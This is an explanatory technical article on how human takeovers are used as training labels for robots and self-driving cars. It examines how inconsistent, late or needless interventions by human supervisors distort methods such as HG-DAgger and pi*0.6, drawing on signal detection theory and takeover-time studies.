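# Human interventions as safety labels for robots and self-driving cars: inconsistent, late and overcautious decisions

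## How a human intervention becomes training data

Learning from interventions is a way of training robots and self-driving cars under human supervision. A person watches the machine work, takes control when it seems about to go wrong, fixes the problem and hands control back. Engineers then retrain the machine on the recording, which contains the person's actions and the moment they stepped in. Many training methods treat that moment as a safety label, a sign that the machine was about to do something unsafe. These labels are inconsistent because people have different thresholds for stepping in, react late, get tired, and sometimes step in when nothing is wrong. How much this harms training depends on what the method takes from the recording, which varies considerably between methods.

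A policy is the trained program that turns sensor readings into the machine's next action. An intervention is a person's act of stopping a running policy or taking control from it; driving researchers also call it a takeover. The correction is what the person does after taking control. The decision to intervene can be wrong even when the correction is good, and vice versa. For example, a driver may grab the wheel far too late and then steer very well. The gate is whatever decides who is in control. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, distinguish human-gated learning, where the person decides, from robot-gated learning, where the machine asks for help. Human gating uses people's ability to see trouble coming, but it requires them to watch the whole time.

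### Imitation learning and compounding error

These methods grew out of imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, an expert performs the task while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions at each step. A learning algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the actions from the readings.

A car that makes ten decisions a second comes up behind a parked van. It should start steering around the van at step 0. If nobody acts, it hits the van at step 40, four seconds later. An expert who drives this stretch a hundred times will start steering at about step 0 every time, so none of the recordings show a car still pointing straight at the van at step 15. A policy cloned from these recordings will soon reach that position if it misses the start of the manoeuvre, perhaps because of an odd shadow. Its training doesn't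 cover that position, so it is likely to make another error, which takes the car somewhere even less like the recordings. This process is called compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which two of them had proved earlier. Let T be the number of decisions in the task, let each decision cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in the states the expert visits. Then the total cost J satisfies

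J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because the policy has T chances to make its first error, each with probability ε, and after that error up to T decisions may go wrong. A minute of driving at ten decisions a second is 600 decisions. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the bound allows an average of 36 wrong decisions in that minute, compared with 0.06 if one error did not lead to others. This is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the number of wrong decisions does grow with the square of the task's length.

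Later theoretical work has revised this picture for both discrete and continuous actions. When actions are discrete, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests that compounding is fairly benign and that changing the loss function used in training may be enough to remove the penalty for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that experiments favouring interactive methods typically did not isolate the effect of the loss, so some of the advantage may not have come from interaction. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that no method working from recordings alone can avoid this if the system's dynamics may be unstable. Cars and robot arms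 have continuous controls, so the case for collecting data while the policy runs still holds for them.

### DAgger: expert actions for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues address compounding error with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. Then the learner runs, and for every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these new state-action pairs to the existing data, retrains the learner on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds, it may execute the expert's choice some fraction of the time, to keep a poor first policy from reaching states that a better one would never reach.

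In the van example, the learner keeps going straight past step 0, and the expert labels step 0 with a gentle turn, step 10 with a firmer one and step 25 with a swerve. The next policy therefore has relevant training data for step 15. The extra cost now grows roughly as uTε, where ε measures disagreement with the expert in the states the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. One wrong action at step 0 adds almost nothing, since nearly four seconds remain, but one more at step 35 may cause the crash. If u is as large as T, the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning.

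DAgger requires a label for every state, including step 0, so nobody has to decide when the driving went wrong. But labeling every state is awkward for people. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second robot task at 20 decisions a second would require 600 labels for each run, and that the person would have to estimate each action without performing it. If the person instead labels live, using controls that are connected only some of the time, the machine's response feels delayed. People tend to overcorrect when they sense that their inputs have lost their effect, as pilots do when their corrections make an aircraft oscillate.

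### HG-DAgger

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) still trains the learner on its own mistakes, but lets the human decide when to take over. "HG" stands for "human-gated."

1. Behavioural cloning produces a first policy. In the driving study this took 10,000 expert actions.
2. The policy drives while the person watches.
3. At each step the person judges whether the car is in the "permitted set", which is simply the set of states that this person considers safe. The gate g equals 0 inside the set and 1 outside it.
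4. When the car leaves the permitted set, the person takes over, has sole control until the car is somewhere safe and stable again, and then hands it back.
5. The computer stores the sensor readings and the person's actions for the steps with g = 1. It stores no training examples from the steps with g = 0.
6. After about 2,000 new expert actions the policy trains again on everything collected so far, and the new version drives the next round. The study ran five such rounds.

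The algorithm also logs the policy's uncertainty at each takeover, from which it derives a risk threshold.

The driving task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, with one car about every 30 metres in a randomly chosen lane. Kelly and colleagues also ran tests on a real vehicle, with a simulated road and obstacles. The supervising driver took control by turning a steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. On five fixed obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues say that these vehicle data are too few to support strong statistical conclusions. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect that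 the human's labels got worse as the policy's share of control grew.

The permitted set exists only in the supervisor's judgement, and the log shows its edge only at the points where the supervisor acted. The supervisor also has more information than the policy. In this study the policy received seven numbers: the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. If a driver swerved because of something those numbers didn't capture, the log would include the correction but not its cause.

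Suppose the driver in the van example takes over at step 25. HG-DAgger adds the hard swerve that begins at step 25 to the dataset and leaves out steps 0 to 24. DAgger would have obtained a label for the gentle turn at step 0, but HG-DAgger does not, because the person was not yet in control. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable for domains in which the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to unsafe situations.

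### Giving corrections more weight

Mandlekar and colleagues objected that HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did on its own. A policy trained only on the human's portions may shift far from what it was before training on interventions and start making new kinds of mistakes. Their variant, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps both portions and draws equal numbers of training examples from each. If the robot controlled 900 steps and the human 100, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. They give human steps extra weight because they assume people will step in near bottlenecks, the parts of a task that demand precise movement, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder.

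They tested this on a simulated robot arm. Operators watched a video stream in a web browser, held down a button on a smartphone to take over, and moved the phone to move the arm. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, the starting policy succeeded 52% of the time. HG-DAgger raised this to 69.6% and Intervention Weighted Regression to 87.5%. The weighted method still reached 85.6% when trained on the data that the operators had collected with HG-DAgger, so better data does not explain the gap. On a second task, threading a rod through a ring, the weighted method reached 87.3%. A version that kept the robot's steps without rebalancing did about as well as HG-DAgger (74.7% against 75.3%), so keeping those steps does not explain the gap alone.

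Keeping the robot's steps has the side effect of adding steps 0 to 24, in which the car heads straight for the van, to the training set as actions to copy. They have a low weight, but training still pulls the new policy toward them.

### Three conclusions from one log

Suppose the driver who took over at step 25 gets past the van and hands control back at step 60. Engineers can conclude from this log that the driver's correction shows what to do, that the behaviour just before the takeover was bad, and that behaviour the driver didn't interrupt was acceptable. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses all three conclusions, while HG-DAgger uses only the first. Each conclusion depends on a different assumption about the person, so the same human fault can invalidate one and barely affect another.

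Copying the correction assumes that the person acts well once in control. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL* by having eight people supervise simulated robots on three manipulation tasks, recording about 200,000 steps over 24 runs. They trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its estimates of value (roughly, how promising a situation or an action is) to score what the people did. The corrections scored lower than both the reference policy's actions and ordinary human demonstrations. They often followed a different strategy from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A policy that copies both strategies can fail to settle on either. In a follow-up with four people, HG-DAgger partly learned the tasks but performed worse than the best method. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute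 this to its copying of flawed corrections.

A late takeover leaves a gap in the correction data. The swerve at step 25 may be exactly right for that step, but the dataset has no example of the easy earlier turn that would have made it unnecessary. Intervening when the policy would have stayed safe anyway does less harm to this data. The log gains some sensible driving in an ordinary situation if the person then drives sensibly, though if they brake for no reason, the policy learns to brake there.

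A method that counts a takeover against the preceding behaviour must choose how far back to assign blame. The policy actions it treats as suspect form the pre-intervention window. With a one-second window, steps 15 to 24 are labelled bad. If the intervention was unnecessary, the result is a false positive, because those ten steps of driving were safe. Each supervisor has an intervention threshold, which is how bad or risky things must look before that person acts. If two supervisors have different thresholds, the same stretch of driving can get opposite labels. A supervisor's threshold can also change with the robot's apparent skill. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports earlier work in which people intervened sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. These errors and inconsistencies directly affect methods such as *RLIF* (2023), which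 derives its reward signal from the expert's decision about when to intervene.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found another problem with blaming the robot's last action for a takeover. The value of the chosen action, relative to the best available one, was nearly the same whether or not people took over at that moment. Progress over the preceding steps separated the two cases much better: takeovers followed periods in which the robot had stalled or lost ground. A takeover is therefore weak evidence about a single action and better evidence about a stretch of behaviour. The study used simulated manipulation tasks, where stalling is the usual sign of trouble. The pattern may not carry over to driving, because a car about to hit a van can make good progress until the last moment.

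The absence of a takeover is the least reliable evidence and by far the most plentiful. In the data of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the robot was in control for roughly four steps in five. Counting all those steps as acceptable assumes that the person was watching, recognised every problem and acted at once. Spencer and colleagues make this assumption in their model, where the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the region of good-enough behaviour. The assumption fails when the person should have stepped in but did not (a missed intervention), which produces a false negative. It also fails when time passes between the policy's error and the human taking control (an intervention delay). In the van example, the delay is 25 steps and the window covers only the last ten, so steps 0 to 14 count as acceptable, including the step at which the car should have started to turn.

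### Current practice

Human-gated corrections now help to train large robot models. A prominent example is Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model, which is a single network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6* how the model improves with experience. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes under an expert operator who can take over. Human raters' judgements determine whether each attempt counts as a success or a failure. From these outcomes, a second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If the predicted number falls by enough after an action, that action gets the text label "Advantage: positive". Other actions get "Advantage: negative". The model trains on all the data with these labels attached,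 and at run time the engineers give it the positive label to produce the better behaviour.

Amin and colleagues do not apply this test to human corrections. They label every action a person performs during a takeover as positive, which they call reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". But they also concede that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality, and that taking over disrupts the robot's execution. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes, and rely on the robot's own practice to improve speed and finer points.

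The moment of takeover gets no label. The value function treats the robot's steps before it like any others, so a badly timed takeover distorts the training much less than it would with a fixed window. But if a rescued attempt counts as a success, the value function learns that attempts which reach a state that needs a rescue tend to end well. A robot error that would have ended in failure without the human can then look like a few seconds of lost time.

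Amin and colleagues report using both kinds of data for one task, box assembly, with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions in each of two rounds. The number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. It is unclear how much the corrections contributed to this gain. On a laundry task, the same method raised output by 50% without any interventions.

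Other groups have adopted the same conventions. *DeMaVLA* (2026) trains a clothes-folding robot with a loop modelled on HG-DAgger, in which the operator takes full control when intervening. *SteerUMI* (2026) uses HG-DAgger as the conventional baseline for a new method. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes two stages of training. One, like π∗0.6, labels every human-controlled stretch as positive. The other keeps only the human-controlled steps from successful attempts. This filter removes many failed corrections but few unnecessary interventions, because an attempt in which nothing was wrong usually succeeds.

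Carmakers' records of human takeovers have also become training data. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses 11,162 takeover segments from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers or safety testers decided when to take the wheel.

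## Why operators intervene at different points

Two people supervising the same robot often take control at different moments. One person may also step in the first time they see a scene but not the second. These two kinds of inconsistency have different causes.

Let p_i(x) be the probability that supervisor i intervenes in situation x, where x covers the last few seconds as well as the current instant. Two supervisors are inconsistent with each other at x if their probabilities differ. One supervisor is inconsistent at x if that person's probability is neither 0 nor 1. Now suppose a log records 1 for an intervention and 0 for none, and the supervisors share the work in fixed proportions. The variance of the label at x is then

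Var(label) = average of p_i(x)(1 − p_i(x)) + variance of p_i(x) across supervisors.

The variance of intervention labels in situation x is the average variance within each supervisor's labels plus the variance between supervisors' intervention rates. If two of four equally busy supervisors always intervene at x and the other two never do, half the labels are 1s and all the variance is between people. If all four intervene half the time, half the labels are still 1s, but all the variance is within people. A log that doesn't record who was on duty looks the same in both cases.

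### Sensitivity and threshold

Operators can also intervene at different points because they differ in how well they tell danger from safety or, independently, in how much evidence of danger they need before acting. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology for yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, separates the two.

In its simplest version, each situation gives the supervisor an impression of danger, which the theory represents as a single number. Safe situations produce numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Dangerous situations produce a bell curve of the same width centred on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The supervisor's sensitivity is d′, the distance between the two curves. The supervisor intervenes whenever the number exceeds a threshold k. The hit rate H is the share of dangerous situations in which the person intervenes,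 and the false-alarm rate F is the same share for safe situations:

H = Φ(d′ − k) and F = Φ(−k),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Anyone who knows H and F can work backwards. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and k = −z(F).

Consider three imaginary supervisors:

| Supervisor | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold k | Intervenes when dangerous | Intervenes when safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
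| Cautious | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Tolerant | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Less perceptive | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |

The cautious and tolerant supervisors recognize danger equally well, but the cautious one intervenes at a lower level of apparent danger. The less perceptive supervisor misses as many dangerous situations as the tolerant one and interrupts as many safe ones as the cautious one. If one situation in ten is dangerous, the cautious supervisor intervenes 37% of the time and the less perceptive one 35%, so counting interventions would hardly distinguish them.

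The theory also relates a threshold to costs. Let p be the share of situations that are dangerous, and let R be the cost of missing a danger divided by the cost of intervening needlessly. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln[(1 − p)/(pR)].

With p = 0.1 and d′ = 2, the cautious supervisor's threshold is best if a miss is about 24 times as bad as a needless intervention, and the tolerant supervisor's is best if a miss is about 3.3 times as bad. The two could therefore agree on every fact about the road and still act differently, because they weigh the two errors differently.

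A supervisor watching a robot makes this decision continuously, so their threshold appears in the log as the time they intervene. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) defines the intervention threshold as the amount of accumulated error the expert tolerates, so a higher threshold produces a later intervention. Slow reactions can delay an intervention too, and engineers cannot tell the two causes apart from the timestamp alone. Ordinary logs also don't show what the policy would have done if the person hadn't taken over, so engineers cannot tell which interventions were false alarms and cannot calculate F.

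### Novices and experts watching the same robot

Showing everyone the same recording avoids part of this problem. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, in which 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. The researchers classified 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. Every participant saw the same pre-recorded robot behaviour until they intervened. Each run included a planned failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per run, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to, which ended the run. The researchers measured the timing of interventions relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at the failure point for 10 seconds.

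Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who waited until closer to the planned failure. Jiang and colleagues attribute the delay to familiarity with the robot, which led people to give it more time to free itself. Novices reacted to plain visual cues such as a halt or a nearby wall.

The difference in timing was statistically significant (p = 0.006) but explains only a small part of the variation. Judging by the reported sums of squares, the choice of tunnel accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in timing and expertise for about 7%. The remaining 60% or so includes both differences between people in the same group and variation within each person. The study can't separate the two because nobody saw the same run twice.

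Five experienced participants are too few to show much about experts, though the comparison of novices with intermediates has 11 people in each group. The statistical test also appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, even though each person contributed four, which would make the result look stronger than it is. Jiang and colleagues also report that the novices' timing varied less, but they base this on how a plot looks, and their formal test found no significant difference in spread between the groups.

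Participants also rated their own timing as early, late or timely after each run. The paper quotes some of their explanations but doesn't report how many chose each rating. The quotations don't always follow the group pattern. A novice thought "I could have intervened quicker", while an experienced participant suspected that a more patient supervisor would have seen the robot correct itself. An intermediate participant described a personal rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall.

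The researchers measured the effect of the interventions by running the simulation forward from each waypoint and comparing the area explored with what the robot covered alone. Intermediate and experienced participants explored more than the robot did alone, but novices did not differ significantly from it (p = 0.13). In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made good progress until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored, and few participants noticed. Confidence was a poor predictor of how much participants helped. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices gave 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2.

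The novices placed worse waypoints, so their poor results may come from the corrections they made and not from stepping in too early. In one run, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow tunnel that it could not easily get through.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether novices have a lower threshold for intervening or lower sensitivity. Jiang and colleagues describe them as more conservative, which suggests a lower threshold. But novices with low sensitivity would also step in early if they couldn't tell a brief hesitation from a permanent halt. Separating the two explanations would require some runs in which the robot hesitates and then recovers, mixed with others in which it doesn't recover. All four runs had a planned failure, so the study doesn't provide a clean false-alarm rate.

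### Stalled progress as a trigger

A threshold model also has to include what people are watching for. Many simulated supervisors in robot learning intervene when the robot's latest action is much worse than the best available one. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers were linked to stalled progress, which is evidence against this rule. The link held for each of their eight participants and on all three tasks. The quality of the corrections varied more, with the human's action better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

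The study's protocol may explain some of this agreement. All eight participants were familiar with controlling robots remotely, and the researchers introduced them to the procedure beforehand. The researchers write that participants intervened when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the briefing used similar words, participants may have watched for stalls because the researchers had told them to.

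Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a simulated supervisor. Let V(s) be a reference policy's estimate of how promising state s is. The model compares the current value with the value k steps earlier (here k is a number of steps, not the threshold from signal detection theory):

P(intervene at step t) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The parameter δ is the least progress that the supervisor accepts over k steps, and α is normally larger than β. Suppose k = 20, δ = 0.05, α = 0.3 and β = 0.03. A robot arm fumbles with a can for 20 steps while the value creeps up from 0.50 to 0.52. The gain of 0.02 is below δ, so the chance of an intervention is 30% at that step. A more patient supervisor with δ = 0 would not regard this as a stall, and the chance would be 3%. Since α and β lie between 0 and 1, the model allows for variation within one person. It has no room for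 differences between people, because the researchers fitted one set of parameters to all participants and tasks. (MILE, another model of human intervention, uses a probit rule, which is mathematically the same as comparing evidence plus bell-shaped noise with a threshold.)

On held-out data, the model flagged 61% of the real interventions, and 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A rule based on the latest action flagged 45% of the real interventions, and 11.4% of its flags were correct. Guessing at random at the human rate scored 8.4% on both measures. Progress was therefore the best of the three predictors, but more than four out of five of the model's flags came when the person left the robot alone.

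The model did much better at ranking training methods. Four people supervised robots learning by each of six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. Simulated training with the progress-based supervisor produced the same ranking, a rank correlation of 1.0. Two random orderings of six items would match only once in 720 times. However, three of the six methods are close variants of one another, and a matching order doesn't imply matching success rates. The result supports using the model as a stand-in for a typical user when comparing methods, but it gives no information about when a particular person would intervene.

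### Drivers who take over unprompted

Most research on takeovers in cars is about how drivers respond to a request from the vehicle. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) notes that discretionary takeovers, which the driver starts by choice, have had much less attention. They are also harder to time, because no alarm marks when to start counting.

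The best direct evidence on individual differences comes from *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 17 Porsche employees commuted in southwestern Germany in a car that controlled its own speed while they steered. They intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 kilometres, or once every 1.7 minutes, and recorded a spoken reason each time. Interventions include changes to the set speed as well as pedal presses. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions came from personal preference, 27.7% from traffic situations that the system could not handle, and 12.3% from faulty map or sensor information.

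Some preferences belonged to a minority of drivers. The system slowed down before a lower speed limit so that the car reached the sign at the legal speed. Six of the 17 drivers made more than 80% of the interventions to brake later. Two drivers never set the speed above the limit, while most of the others did so at least once. Part of the difference between drivers reflects the roads, because they had different commutes and someone whose route has no sharp bends can't intervene in one.

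A single threshold also doesn't fully describe a driver's behaviour. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of the commuting data in which drivers intervened consistently in a few particular curves and left the system alone in similar ones. A driver may know that one of those curves has a good view ahead or a rough surface. The interventions could then look inconsistent to an engineer comparing curve radii, yet be a consistent response to something the log doesn't record. People also vary in how they drive when they have control. *Characterizing Within-Driver Variability in Driving Dynamics During Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers* (2022) measured variation within each driver and found that its pattern differed from person to person.

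What drivers have in common is easier to see in larger datasets. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. For cars closing in on a vehicle ahead, they calculated looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. At a constant speed, a car three seconds from a parked van has a looming value of 1/3 per second. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven the preceding second. Takeovers were more likely when the real car's looming exceeded the simulated driver's. Each additional 0.01 per second raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second by about 20%.

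As with the stalled robots, people seem to respond to the machine's recent behavior, and a car that hasn't braked when a person would have may be the driving equivalent of a stall. But the new measure improved prediction only slightly, raising the score from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Individual thresholds may explain some of the remaining variation, but Wang and Zhou do not estimate a threshold for each driver.

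### Pooling two operators' logs

Suppose the car from the earlier example is heading for the parked van and will hit it at step 40 if nobody acts. Operator A always takes over with 3 seconds left, at step 10. Operator B always takes over with 1.5 seconds left, at step 25. Out of 100 such approaches, A supervises 60 and B supervises 40. An engineer pools the logs, removes the names and trains a classifier to predict from the car's state whether a person will intervene at that step. The engineer then uses the classifier's output as an estimate of danger.

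With 3 seconds left, the car's state is identical in all 100 logs, but 60 have the label "intervention". A classifier trained with the usual loss functions will estimate the probability of intervention at 0.6, which is A's share of the logs. If the roster changes so that A supervises only 20 of the 100 approaches, the estimate falls to 0.2, even though the car, the road and the van are the same.

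Below 3 seconds, A's logs contain no policy driving at all, because A is at the wheel. Every remaining example of the policy in control comes from B, who sees no reason to act yet. The estimated danger therefore drops from 0.6 to zero as the car gets closer to the van, and stays there until 1.5 seconds. Labelling the second before each takeover as bad doesn't remove the problem:

| Time left | Steps | Whose logs show the policy driving | Share with a takeover at each step | Share labelled bad, one-second window |
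|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 3.1 s | 0–9 | A and B | 0% | 60% |
| 3.0 s | 10 | A and B, until A takes over | 60% | 0% |
| 2.9 to 2.6 s | 11–14 | B | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5 to 1.6 s | 15–24 | B | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 s | 25 | B, until B takes over | 100% | None left to label |

With the window, the policy's driving counts as mostly bad at first, then perfectly acceptable for half a second, then entirely bad, which doesn't match any single operator's judgment.

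Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for data on when events happen, would partly solve this by estimating the probability that an operator has intervened by a given time. For this roster, the probability is 0 until the van is 3 seconds away, 0.6 from then until it is 1.5 seconds away, and 1 afterwards. It never falls as the van gets closer, but it still depends on how many shifts A works.

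Real operators are less consistent. A will sometimes wait until 2.5 seconds, which adds some examples of the policy's driving to the empty stretch. But A is more likely to wait when the scene looks milder or when A is paying less attention, so these examples will tend to make the policy's driving there look safer than A would normally judge it.

The difference between these two operators is a much smaller problem for a method that only copies corrections. A provides examples of steering from step 10, and B of a swerve from step 25. These examples come from different states, so they don't conflict, and together they cover more of the approach than either operator's logs alone.

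### When averaging is justified

Averaging works well if the operators share a threshold and differ only by independent errors. If several operators mean to step in at 2 seconds but miss by half a second in either direction, the average of their times will be close to 2. With 25 interventions, the standard error falls from half a second to a tenth. If A and B have different thresholds, more data gives a more precise estimate of an average of the two. Weighting them equally gives 2.25 seconds, a time when neither would choose to intervene.

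A pooled intervention rate can also be enough for a narrower purpose, such as planning how many remote operators a company needs. The company can use it to estimate how often its staff will intervene, as long as the mix of staff stays the same. The progress-based supervisor also uses one set of parameters for everyone, yet it ranked the learning methods correctly.

If operators differ in sensitivity, weighting them equally discards information. Better judges should count for more, and engineers need known outcomes to identify them. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, took a step toward this by fitting separate models of novices and experts to data from the 27 participants in the tunnel study. They assigned participants of intermediate skill to one group or the other by performance. Each simulated supervisor keeps one typical distance between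 robot and waypoint throughout a run, which preserves some individual differences. These models describe where people send the robot. For timing, the researchers created extra training data by moving the recorded interventions slightly earlier or later, in effect treating small timing differences as noise.

Differences in threshold can reflect legitimate disagreement about acceptable risk. One way to test this is to show the operators what the policy would have done and see whether they still disagree. If B had not noticed that the car was failing to turn, the replay would change B's mind. If B had noticed and thought 1.5 seconds was enough, the two operators would still disagree, because they weigh a possible crash against a needless interruption differently. Pooling their labels gives more weight to whoever worked more shifts. The organisation responsible for the car could instead choose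 a threshold openly and ask its operators to apply it.

When operators disagree mainly about comfort, the system may not need the same threshold for everyone. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues had 43 people drive the same simulated road with a speed controller that learned from each driver's interventions. The share of driving time with an intervention in effect fell from 54.7% to 23.0%, and 40 of the 43 rated the adapted speed profile higher. Every driver tried the standard system first, so practice may have contributed. The experiment also did not test a controller trained on all the drivers' interventions together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from personalisation.

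A system that learns each driver's preferences can learn unacceptable behavior, even when those preferences are consistent. In the commuting study, about 85% of the preference-based speed changes on straight roads were increases, mostly to speeds above the legal limit. A system that learned these preferences would learn to speed, which would also put other road users at risk.

Physics also limits how much an operator's threshold can depend on personal preference. At 50 km/h, operator B takes over about 21 metres from the van. On a dry road, braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so B has a small margin if braking starts at once. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 24 metres, so braking at B's usual point would not prevent the crash.

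## How long people take to intervene

An operator who means to take over with 3 seconds left may only manage it with 1 second left. Researchers have measured this delay in well over a hundred driving studies, most of them by timing how quickly people respond to an alarm. But people whose takeovers are used as safety labels usually get no alarm and have to notice the error themselves.

### The parts of the delay

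Suppose the car in the van example keeps going straight at step 0. Six things happen before the driver has the car under control:

1. The error becomes visible. At step 0 the car looks the same whether or not it is about to turn. A watcher may only be able to tell at step 5.
2. The driver notices that the car isn't turning.
3. The driver judges whether this is dangerous.
4. The driver decides whether to brake, steer or do both.
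5. The driver's hands and feet reach the controls and make the first input.
6. The car responds, and the driver gains effective control.

Some of these steps overlap. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, describe physical, visual and cognitive processes that run side by side, so the slowest one determines when the driver is ready. As a simplification, the time to the first input is

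delay = time until visible + time to notice + the longer of (judging and deciding) and (reaching the controls).

If these four steps take 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 seconds, the delay is 1.8 seconds, because the driver reaches for the wheel (0.4 seconds) while still judging the situation (0.8 seconds). Resting a hand on the wheel would therefore not shorten this driver's delay. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to put down a phone and reach the wheel, the delay grows to 2.5 seconds.

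The time drivers take to reach the controls can still matter a great deal. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* identifies a separate "hands-on time" in drivers of partially automated cars and reports steering reaction times of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. In this simulator study, none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane when the system reached its limits in a bend. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator.

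Most driving studies measure the time until the driver's first clear input, usually 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake-pedal travel. Drivers gain effective control later, sometimes much later.

### Network lag and deliberate waiting

When the operator is remote, the connection adds a further delay. If the video arrives 0.2 seconds late and the command takes 0.1 seconds to travel back, the robot's log records every takeover 0.3 seconds later than it otherwise would. Engineers can measure this delay with synchronised clocks at both ends and subtract it, even if it varies.

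A person may also notice the error promptly but wait to see whether the machine recovers, as some supervisors did in the tunnel study. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) use an older distinction between a driver's ability to intervene quickly and their motivation to do so. Drivers with more time take longer to intervene, partly because they check their mirrors and adjust their posture first.

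A takeover at step 25 could therefore come from a driver who looked away and noticed at step 18, from one who noticed at step 8 and gave the car another second to turn, or from a remote operator who acted at step 20 over a connection with half a second of lag. Eye tracking and sensors on the wheel and pedals would help to distinguish these cases. For example, an early glance at the van followed by hands hovering over the wheel suggests that the driver was deliberately waiting.

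### Responses to an alarm

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from a takeover request or a critical event to the driver's intervention. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is a poor measure of how fast they could have acted.

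Comparisons within studies give a better idea of what affects the delay:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The time budget is how long the driver has before the car crashes or the automation reaches its limit. Practice affects how long people take to intervene, and most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so the laboratory results call for caution.

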